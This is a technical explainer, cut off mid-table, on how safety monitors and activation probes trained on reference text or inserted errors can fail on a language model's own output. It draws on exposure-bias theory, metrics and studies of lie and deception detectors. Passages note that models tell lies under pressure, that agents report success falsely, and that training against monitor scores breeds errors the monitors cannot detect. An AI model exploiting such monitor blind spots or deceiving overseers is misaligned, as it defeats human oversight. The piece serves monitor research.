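# Training safety monitors on reference text or on the model's own output

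## What a monitor reads in training and in use

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's text, or the model's internal activity as it writes, for errors or misbehaviour. Developers build monitors to catch fabricated facts, lies or dangerous requests, and usually to pass suspicious cases on to a person or a more expensive check. A monitor learns from labelled examples, many of which the monitored model did not write. They may be summaries by journalists, correct answers with mistakes added on purpose, or another model's replies. In use, the monitor reads the monitored model's own output, and it can fail on that output even if it does well on text from other sources.

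In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, summarise news articles, then built monitors to score every word for unsupported claims. A true statement still counts as an error if the article neither states nor implies it. In one example, the article reports a forecast of 13 to 19 named storms, including six to nine hurricanes, but the model's summary gives six to 11 hurricanes. A good monitor flags only the "11" in that sentence.

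### How the model writes, and what the monitor sees

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes how the model takes in the whole prompt at once, then produces output tokens one at a time, each dependent on the tokens before it. Given the prompt *u* and the response tokens so far, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability p(*x*ₜ | *u*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) for every possible next token *x*ₜ, picks one, appends it and repeats.

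The prompt together with the response up to a given token is the prefix. A gold prefix comes from reference text, usually the work of people, and an own prefix comes from the monitored model. The distinction matters because mistakes stay in the prefix. Once the model has written "11", every later token follows a summary with a wrong number in it, a position in which a correct human summary never puts the model. (Research on text generation knows a related mismatch as exposure bias: a generator trains on gold prefixes but must continue its own.)

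Monitors differ in how much of this they see. A text monitor is a separate model that reads the words, here the article and the summary, and returns a score. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the monitored model computes at each token. The simplest probe is linear. If **h**ᵢ is the activation vector at token *i*, the probe's estimate that the token belongs to an error is

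p(error at *i*) = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*),

where **w** and *b* are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried a probe that takes a weighted average of the activations at all response tokens so far, which helps when the evidence for an error lies several words back.

Probes are attractive because they read activations the monitored model computes anyway, so they add almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions could lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as text monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. The best text monitors still performed better, and the researchers suggest using probes as a first filter.

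Step-by-step reasoning checkers score each step of a worked solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. Like monitors that score tokens, they judge something that follows a prefix, and an early mistake in the model's own reasoning changes what every later step looks like. A monitor may also read a whole chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has compared a judge of this type with two activation probes and a log-probability classifier on models that say the opposite of what they believe.

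A change in the source of the text affects a text monitor only through differences in the words, such as style or typical mistakes. A probe can also be affected by differences in how the monitored model processes those words, because its input reflects that processing.

### Where training text comes from

Text is on-policy when the monitored model produced it under the conditions of use, and off-policy otherwise. Developers can choose from five main sources of text.

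| Training text | Who wrote the words | Who made the error | Cost to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | People, usually for some other purpose | Nobody, if the text is as good as intended | Low: datasets already contain it |
| Reference text with inserted errors | People, apart from any edited words | An annotator, a program or another model | Moderate: the edit supplies the label, but someone must check that the edit worked |
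| Borrowed text | A person or another model | The same person or model, if there is an error | Low to moderate: easy to collect in bulk, though labels may cost extra |
| Elicited output | The monitored model, under an added instruction or pressure | The monitored model, in response to that pressure | Moderate to high: many scenarios to design, and doubtful labels to review |
| Ordinary own output | The monitored model, under the conditions of use | The monitored model, with no one asking for it | High: the text is cheap, but someone must find and mark each error |

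A model's ordinary output is expensive to label because the errors could be anywhere and annotators have to find them. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark each response, and counted a token as an error if at least two had marked it. Agreement on the news summaries was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Of 4,684 summaries, 28% contained at least one unsupported span. That rate partly reflects the sampling settings, which the researchers chose to yield enough errors and enough clean responses. A developer whose model errs once in a hundred summaries would have to pay annotators to check many clean ones.

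A language model can replace human annotators with some loss of accuracy, but a monitor trained on its labels also learns from the incorrect ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in other models' long answers. A human annotator agreed with it in 84% of 50 sampled cases. In a separate test on paraphrased Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labeling pipeline found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged entities.

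Inserting errors removes the need to search for them, because whoever makes an error knows where it is. The edit can be made to the source instead of the response. For a dialogue dataset, CH-Wang and colleagues kept the human reply and had ChatGPT rewrite the source sentence so that the reply no longer agreed with it. This saved less work than they had hoped, because people had to correct and validate much of ChatGPT's output. For a set of restaurant descriptions, they used a program to remove or swap facts in the source, then checked by hand that the description had become wrong.

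Borrowed text can take very little work to prepare. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detectors, feeds the same factual statement to the model as if it were the model's own answer, once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one, and uses the prompt to label each example. Machine-written examples can have quirks, however. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for user messages with high and low stakes, and its first attempts relied so much on particular words that the researchers had to redesign the process and filter the results.

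Elicited output must be labeled carefully. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a question neutrally to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure, such as a role-play or a threat. They treated an answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a candidate lie. A second model, GPT-5, then reviewed the candidates with full information, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Hopkins and colleagues call these lies on-policy because the model wrote them itself. Under the stricter definition, they are on-policy only if the model will face similar pressure in use.

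Clean reference text cannot train an error detector by itself. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and in clean text every label is "no error". The probe can meet that objective by making *b* a large negative number, which gives every token a score near zero whatever the activations are. Nothing in the data pushes **w** towards a direction that separates correct claims from errors. If the model's own errors are added as positive examples but all the negatives are human text, the probe can score perfectly by recognising whether the model or a person wrote the text. Both classes need to come from the same source, or at least from an overlapping mix of sources.

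### Forced decoding is not the problem

Labels usually arrive long after the text is written, so researchers train a probe on saved summaries. In a process called forced decoding, or teacher forcing, they feed each summary back through the model token by token and record the activations, without letting the model choose any tokens. This process can seem to cause the mismatch, because the model appears to be reading in training and writing in use.

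A standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, performs the same mathematical operations whether it processes saved tokens in parallel or generates them one by one. The activations at a token depend on the model's weights and on the tokens up to that point. The next token is chosen at random after those activations are computed, and the choice affects later activations only through the token it adds. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the prompt and the response are therefore enough to reconstruct the activations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same fact to check whether a hosting company runs the model it advertises, by replaying the company's output through a trusted copy.

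The remaining difference is numerical noise. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order varies with hardware and software. The noise is usually small. With the same random seed, over 98% of the tokens in the replays matched. The noise was larger for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Switching software for this model produced some differences as large as those from deliberately reducing numerical precision. A developer with such a model would benefit from recording training activations on the same software that will serve the monitor.

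Karvonen and colleagues also point out that matching activations show only that a text could have passed through the model, not that the model chose it. Someone could paste in any text and record valid activations for it.

The mismatch therefore comes from whose text fills the prefix, which can have a large effect on activations. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) kept the model and chat format fixed and varied only whether the assistant's turns came from the model itself or from a small Qwen model. They then examined how the activations encoded how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the model was about the next one. The directions that encoded this information in the model's own turns were nearly at right angles to those that encoded it in Qwen's. Each of five large models was also more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when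 reading any other model's. This effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

These results fit with the point about forced decoding. A model's own text consists largely of tokens to which it gave high probability, while another writer's text contains more tokens that the model finds unlikely. If another writer produced the same tokens after the same prompt, the activations would be the same. G. and Lindsey showed that a probe's input changes with the writer, but they did not test error detectors, so their work does not show how much this change degrades any particular probe.

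Even when the model wrote every word of a text, its recorded activations will differ from those it had while writing if the prompt has changed. Suppose a developer tells the model to summarise an article and slip in a false number, saves the summary, deletes the instruction and then records activations with only the article as the prompt. The probe is then trained on a model reading an odd summary that it might never have written without the instruction, rather than on a model following an order to deceive. G. and Lindsey found a similar effect with personas. Llama-3.1-70B was more certain about the next token when it read text under the system prompt that had produced it than under a different one. If the developer keeps the instruction, however, the probe may learn to detect the instruction, which will be absent in use.

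The prefix can also change by accident. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a technical post about training agents, describes several ways this happens. A model may write "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo", and a program that saves only the text will later encode it as one. Chat templates are the code that turns a conversation into a single prompt. Some delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, and others alter the spacing inside a tool call. Saving the exact token sequence, including the prompt, avoids all three problems.

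### How to score a monitor

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a batch of summaries contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and the monitor flags 70 of the unsupported claims and 90 of the supported ones.

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of errors that the monitor flags: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
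- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 70 of 160, or 44%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.44 × 0.70 ÷ (0.44 + 0.70), or 0.54.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes just AUC) is the chance that a random error scores higher than a random correct item. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error is ahead in five of the six pairs, which gives 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

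The 70% and 10% figures are close to what good probes achieve. On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 65% of fabricated entities at a 10% false positive rate. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when the false positive rate must be very low. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best text monitor.

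Precision and F1 depend on how common errors are. If only 100 claims in 10,000 were unsupported, the same monitor would raise 990 false alarms for its 70 correct flags, and precision would fall from 44% to under 7%. When errors are common, even random guessing can get a high F1. In CH-Wang and colleagues' dialogue data, 70% of the model's responses contained an error, and guessing at a well-chosen rate reached an F1 of 0.79. An F1 of 0.8 is barely better than guessing on that dataset, but it would be excellent on their news summaries, where guessing reached only 0.43.

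The false positive rate is especially important to check when a monitor moves from one source of text to another. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) compared lie detectors at the threshold where each caught 90% of deceptive responses. On Llama, a detector trained on data from the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest responses, while one trained on data from a different dataset flagged 14%. AUROC can miss this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by 0.3 when a monitor goes from reference summaries to the model's own, the AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 now flags every correct claim that used to score above 0.2. A fair test sets the threshold on the data available in training, then counts false alarms on the model's own output.

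## What research on exposure bias implies for monitors

Exposure bias is the mismatch that arises when a generator is trained to continue reference text but has to continue its own output when used. It has been studied for longer and in more depth than the corresponding mismatch in monitors. Researchers have worked out how bad its effects could be in theory, argued about how bad they are in practice, and recently tested how large models behave once their context contains mistakes. A monitor faces only part of this problem, because it reads the text without writing it.

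### The mismatch in a generator

Let *r* be the distribution of reference text and *p* the model. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss

L = −E₍ₓ ∼ ᵣ₎ Σₜ log p(*x*ₜ | *u*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁),

where E is an average over reference texts. Every prefix in this sum is a gold prefix. During generation, everything after the prompt comes from *p* instead. A model can therefore reach a low loss and still do badly after prefixes that reference writers rarely produce.

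This weakness is hard to measure with human text, because nobody has written the correct continuation of the model's own prefix. Studies of distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, avoid the difficulty because the teacher can give next-token probabilities after any prefix. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as

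EB = (average ℓ(*s*) over student prefixes) − (average ℓ(*s*) over teacher prefixes),

where ℓ(*s*) is the gap between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities after prefix *s*.

A student's error on its own prefixes is its error on teacher prefixes plus its exposure bias, and the two can move in opposite directions. The researchers started with students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, then added training on single tokens sampled from the teacher. This made the students worse at imitating the teacher on teacher prefixes but better on benchmarks, because their exposure bias fell by more than their error on teacher prefixes rose. The students that scored best on teacher prefixes were therefore not the ones that did best on benchmarks.

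### How one mistake can lead to others

The standard worst-case result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as how to steer a car in a racing game. A program trained only on good driving has no examples of what to do at the edge of the track. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error from this gap in training can grow with the square of the number of steps.

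Suppose that, in situations the expert reaches, the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε per step, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The learner stays in the same situations as the expert until its first mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in *T* steps is at most ε*T*. After a mistake, the learner may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run, and at worst it incurs the full penalty on all *T* steps. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most ε*T*². With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, mistakes with no lasting effect would add at most 0.1 on average, while the bound allows 10.

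A two-button game in the lecture notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) shows how one mistake can spoil everything after it. In each round the player sees a 0 or a 1. In the first round the right button is the one shown, and in later rounds it depends on both the picture and the previous answer. A player who knows the rule but slips once will press the wrong button in every round until a second slip cancels the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence where each output depends on the one before:

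*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100 this gives about 29 mistakes. The same learner would make one mistake on average if given the correct previous output at every step.

In most tasks, a mistake does less lasting harm than in this game. Ross and colleagues also prove that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra loss is at most *k*ε*T*, where *k* is the most that a single mistake can add to later losses. When a competent driver could get back on course within a few steps, *k* is small and the loss grows only in proportion to *T*. This guarantee requires the learner to have a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, so methods such as DAgger collect the expert's decisions in those situations.

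### How far a monitor's input can drift

A similar argument limits how much worse a monitor can do on the model's output than on reference text. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Suppose that at some point in the storm summary a person would write "nine" with probability 0.90 and "11" with probability 0.10, while the model's probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11. The distance between the two distributions is 0.01.

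If the distance between the model's and the reference writers' next-token distributions is at most ε for every prefix, then the distance between their distributions of *t*-token prefixes is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*. We can show this by drawing a reference text and a model text together so that they match as often as possible. While the two prefixes are identical, the next tokens match with probability at least 1 − ε, so the texts match for *t* tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)^*t*. The two distributions of prefixes can differ only in the remaining cases.

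"The monitor gives the wrong verdict" is an event whose probability depends on the prefix, so the same limit applies to it:

error on own prefixes ≤ error on gold prefixes + 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*.

| Prefix length | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 tokens | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 500 tokens | 39% | 99% | over 99% |

With ε = 0.01, a monitor that is wrong on 5% of gold prefixes could be wrong on up to 15% of the model's own prefixes at 10 tokens and up to 68% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, the bound rules out almost no error rates.

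The argument holds only if the same prompt and response always get the same label. Summaries meet this condition, since anyone can compare the claim with the article, but lies do not. A false sentence is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and two models can write the same sentence with different beliefs.

It can also fail for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents just after they had changed a database in a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers kept the message reporting success, but in half the cases they restored the database to its earlier state. The transcript was the same either way, but its report of success was false when the database had been restored. A monitor that reads only the transcript up to that point cannot tell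 whether the report is true.

The bound also concerns the overall error rate, which may change little even when the monitor misses every rare error. Suppose 1% of reference claims are wrong and the monitor catches all of them. If the model also gets 1% of claims wrong, but in ways the monitor always misses, the two distributions can differ by as little as 0.01. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 99%, while recall falls from 100% to zero.

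### Why the worst case is usually far off

The bound counts every difference between two texts, including differences that don't affect the monitor. If a model tends to write "roughly" where people tend to write "about", a few hundred tokens may be enough to tell their writing apart almost every time. But a monitor that compares the numbers in a summary with those in the article would do equally well on both kinds of summary.

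A monitor's error rate can differ between reference text and the model's own output only if the joint distribution of its scores and the true labels differs. These joint distributions never differ more than the distributions of the texts do, and they may differ much less. Two kinds of change matter. The model's correct text may contain features that the monitor has learned to associate with errors, or the model's errors may lack those features.

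A linear probe is partly protected from activation changes caused by the source of the text. If the source changes an activation vector from **h** to **h′**, the probe's raw score changes by **w** · (**h′** − **h**), so a change at right angles to **w** has no effect on the score, however large it is. The activation changes that G. and Lindsey measured would therefore affect a probe only to the extent that they lie along **w**.

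Tokens also differ in how much they affect what follows. Wang, Lv Kacuila and their co-authors measure this for generators by forcing one token at one point, letting the teacher choose everything else, and recording how much the student's loss rises. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in a calculation can make every later step wrong, while changing "excellent" to "great" in a conversation usually has little effect. For a fact-checking monitor, the tokens that matter most are likely to be names, numbers and words such as "not". A model could differ from reference writers at almost every other token without making the monitor less accurate.

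### The dispute over generators

Research on generators helps check how pessimistic these bounds are. By 2019, researchers had proposed many remedies for exposure bias, but few had measured how much harm the mismatch did. One such remedy was scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into its training prefixes. The main studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their numbers are of historical interest, but their methods and disagreements are still useful.

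He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-Ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own prefixes were damaging its output, it should write much better after prefixes of real text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. After a 20-token prompt, they gave it either the next 20 to 60 tokens of the real article or the same number of its own tokens, then had it write 20 more. On standard automatic scores, real prefixes improved the continuation by about 1% or less, and the advantage did not grow steadily with prefix length. A more severe mismatch did hurt the output, with scores 11% to 14% higher after normal real prefixes than after real prefixes with their words shuffled.

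Human raters also found only small differences. At a prefix length of 60, they rated continuation quality 3.61 out of 5 after gold prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. Scores for consistency with the prefix were 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. He et al. concluded that models can recover from their own imperfect text, and that errors did not build up as people had expected from the theory.

Another of their experiments shows how loose the drift bound can be. They treated one trained model as the source of "real" text, so that its exact probabilities were available, and trained a smaller model on samples from it. After 60 tokens, the average divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was about 0.11, using a measure that is never larger than total variation distance. So ε was at least 0.1, and the bound on the distance between 60-token prefixes was over 99%, which allows for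 almost completely different prefixes. Yet the smaller model's predictions were only about 1% further from the larger model's after prefixes it had generated than after "real" ones.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned whether exposure bias was a separate problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the real tokens before it, so maximising the probability of the training texts requires gold prefixes. If the model learned the distribution of real text perfectly, its own prefixes would have the same distribution as gold ones and the mismatch would disappear. Schmidt concluded that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, as judged by some measure of quality other than the training loss. This description also fits monitors well. A perfect rule for recognising errors would work on any text, so the mismatch harms a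 monitor only when it has learned an imperfect rule that happens to work on its training text.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion about generators. They treated text generation as imitation learning, with the prefix as the situation and the next token as the decision. Using 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, they had the smallest GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia articles up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia served as the expert. They defined excess error as

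(total error on own prefixes − *l*ε) / *l*ε × 100%,

where *l* is the length and ε is the average error per token on gold prefixes. If mistakes had no effect on later tokens, the result would be zero.

The excess error was 61% when the model always chose its most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations and picks the best. It was 25% to 49% when the model sampled tokens from its predicted probabilities or a modified version of them. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, measures how well the model predicts gold text, and it did not reflect this growth. It correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token on gold prefixes, but only weakly (0.40) with the error per token during generation.

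The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues mostly chose tokens at random and scored 20-token continuations of fairly short prefixes. Arora and colleagues followed much longer texts and found the largest effects with methods that tend to make a small model repeat itself. Their measure also relies on the expert's probabilities after repetitive text, which was rare in the expert's own training data. Even so, at 512 tokens the quadratic bound would allow an excess of 51,100%, so a measured excess of 70% is very close to the lower limit.

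Researchers still use this kind of measure. *DistillLens* (2026) uses excess error to evaluate student models, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the error that models handling both images and text accumulate on reference prefixes and on their own. The second study found that the gap widened over responses of more than 100 tokens. But the gap between running totals would widen even if the gap at each token stayed constant, so this result alone does not show that mistakes lead to more mistakes.

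### Large models and mistakes in their context

In more recent experiments, researchers control the mistakes directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a simple but long task. The prompt assigned a number to each word in a list. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a fall in accuracy meant that the model was making new mistakes.

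Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if every earlier answer was correct, but they still made more mistakes when earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that models trained to predict likely text tend to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

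Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, but acknowledged that it is often unclear which steps in such runs are wrong.

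Reasoning offers less protection when the mistake concerns the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check those solutions before solving the problem again. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
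|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy after seeing a wrong solution, and on the previous year's problems one wrong solution had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Weaker models lost accuracy even when the prompt labeled the solution as wrong. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared as diagrams, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were also closer to it in structure than attempts made without it. The wrong solutions came from a few open models, so many of the models tested were reading another model's mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B also lost accuracy when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

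These results suggest that errors in a model's own output come in clusters. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, about 17% of them follow an earlier error in the same answer. If the chance rises to 20% after the first error, about 67% do. A monitor trained on reference texts that each contain one inserted error would have no examples of these later errors, even though they would be most of the model's errors in the second case.

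A model may also be more confident when it repeats an error. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated one of those answers. The models became more certain after seeing an answer in context, even if it was wrong. A monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty might therefore catch an error the first time but miss it when the model repeats it.

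Pakhomov and colleagues found that telling an agent about a mistake helped it more than editing the mistake out of its history. They tested this at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 taking over the task. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value reduced the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place and the history no longer showed it. A transcript cleaned in this way might look like tidier training text for a monitor, but it would be a poor example of correct behaviour because it misreports what the agent did.

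### What carries over to monitors

Unfamiliar input is a problem for monitors as well as generators. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied large teacher models that assessed text from a small student, much as a monitor would. The teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the texts grew longer, the teachers' next-token predictions after student text also moved further from their predictions after teacher text. The researchers call this reversed exposure bias and argue that it makes the teacher's guidance unreliable.

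Neither measurement proves that the teachers judged badly. A model usually gives its own tokens higher probabilities than another model would, and predictions should differ once two texts diverge. To prove bad judgment, researchers would need to label the student's steps correctly and compare the teacher's accuracy on the two kinds of text. This test is easier to run for a monitor than for a generator, because an annotator can label the model's own output without deciding what a person would have written next.

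The finding about perplexity also applies to monitors, since a monitor can be accurate on reference text and still fail on the model's output. A small gap between the two accuracies does not prove that a monitor is good. He and colleagues point out that a generator that ignores its prefix has no exposure bias. Similarly, a monitor that gives every claim the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 on both kinds of text.

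However, training on the system's own prefixes is not always better. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches long documents for a chain of relevant passages, choosing each one based on those before it. Like a monitor, the system scores text rather than writing it. One version was trained on correct earlier choices and another on predicted ones, which were sometimes wrong. Their scores were within 0.04 of each other on documents of the length used in training, and the version trained on predicted choices got worse faster as documents grew longer. The paper's explanation is that the correct passage usually outscored the others by a wide margin, so a small change in the prefix rarely changed the choice. A monitor with a wide margin between correct claims and errors would have similar protection, since a shift in its scores matters only if it moves some across the threshold.

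Compounding does not carry over to a monitor that only observes. If it wrongly flags "nine" in the storm summary, the model still continues from "nine", and the next prefix is the same as it would have been without the monitor. Let δ be the monitor's error rate on gold prefixes. Over *T* tokens, the expected number of wrong verdicts on the model's output is at most

δ*T* + Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)^*t*].

The sum depends only on how much the model differs from the reference writers. For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, it is about 37 regardless of how good the monitor is. While ε*T* is small, the sum grows quadratically, roughly as ε*T*²/2, as in imitation learning. Here, though, all the quadratic growth comes from the generator's drift, and the monitor's own mistakes add only δ*T*.

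This changes if the monitor reads its own earlier verdicts. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) examines models that label the emotion in a stream of speech, where an earlier label can influence later ones. A safety monitor that keeps a running summary of suspicious behavior could have the same problem, since one false alarm might make the next more likely.

The mix of errors in the text also changes if the system acts on the monitor's verdicts. Suppose a monitor catches 70 of 100 unsupported claims and the system replaces them with correct ones. The monitor missed all 30 remaining errors, so its recall on the final text is zero. If the system instead returns to an earlier point whenever the monitor flags an error, every later prefix contains only mistakes that the monitor missed, and self-conditioning may lead the model to make more like them. Rewarding a model for low monitor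 scores has a similar effect, because training then favours errors that the monitor cannot detect. Testing the monitor on text that the model produced without its intervention would reveal none of these changes.

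## How to measure the gap between training text and the model's own output

The bounds in the previous section allow anything from no loss to complete failure, so a developer has to test each monitor on the model's own output. A monitor may score low on this test because its training text was unsuitable, or because the model's errors are hard for any monitor to find. To distinguish these causes, a developer can train several monitors that differ only in the source of their training text, then test each one on text from every source.

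### The train-and-test matrix

Suppose a developer has labelled examples from reference text with inserted errors and from the model's ordinary output. The developer splits each source into a training part and a test part, keeping all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split. The developer then trains one monitor on each training part, using the same architecture and settings, and scores both monitors on both test parts, which gives a two-by-two matrix of scores.

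| Training text | Score on inserted errors | Score on own output |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | *A* | *B* |
| Own output | *C* | *D* |

The column difference *D* − *B* is the performance lost by training on inserted errors. Both scores come from the same test, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. The row difference *A* − *B* is how much a test on inserted errors overstates the monitor's performance in use. It combines the effect of the mismatch with any difference in difficulty between the two tests.

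*C* is worth measuring even if nobody plans to use a monitor on inserted errors, because it helps explain why *D* is higher than *B*. If the model's own output were simply better training material, perhaps because its labels were cleaner, *C* would also be higher than *A*. If instead each monitor scores higher than the other on the kind of text it was trained on, the two monitors have learned different rules.

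Scores can differ greatly between tests even when training isn't the cause. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests how well general-purpose models find the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. Neither model was specially trained on one kind of caption, so the gap comes from the tests. The models ranked in much the same order on both.

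A row difference can also be negative. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models' own answers, then tested each probe on all five sets of answers. Every probe did better on smaller models' answers than on larger models' answers. The researchers suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise that a larger model's claim is true.

The column difference is informative only if the training sets match in other ways. Size is the easiest to control, and plotting scores against training size also shows whether more data would close the gap. Obeso and colleagues did this for short trivia answers and long factual answers from the same model. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long answers at every training size. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed by less than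 0.05. Response format can therefore create a mismatch even when the monitored model wrote all of the text.

Labelling rules must match too. In *Mycelium*, a comparison of datasets for detecting unsupported claims, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that scores are comparable only when the definition of an error, the unit of text, the metric and the thresholding are similar. To illustrate this, they treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and scored them against the other annotators' marks. When only exact matches counted, the average F1 was 0.29 against the text that most of the others had marked and 0.07 against everything that any of them had marked. A similar gap could appear between two otherwise identical training sources if annotators mark single words in one and whole phrases in the other.

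The error rate in the training data influences how readily a monitor flags anything, and the error rate in the test data changes its F1. The simplest remedy is to sample every source so that the same share of examples contains errors, then report AUROC alongside recall and the false positive rate.

### Natural and inserted errors in Llama-2-13B

CH-Wang and colleagues filled in all four cells for three tasks: news summaries, dialogue replies based on a given fact, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. The natural errors were those annotators marked in Llama-2-13B's responses. In the inserted set, half the examples contained errors and half were gold references, so Llama-2 had written none of the responses.

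The news summary task used BUMP, an existing dataset in which people had edited reference summaries to make them wrong. The errors in the other two tasks came from changing the source facts instead, so a correct example and an incorrect one could contain exactly the same reply. In all three tasks, switching from inserted to natural errors changed both who wrote the text and how the error arose.

Their best monitor judged whether a response contained any error by combining the predictions of attention-weighted probes from all layers. The table shows its F1 score.

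| Task | Training text | F1 on natural errors | F1 on inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
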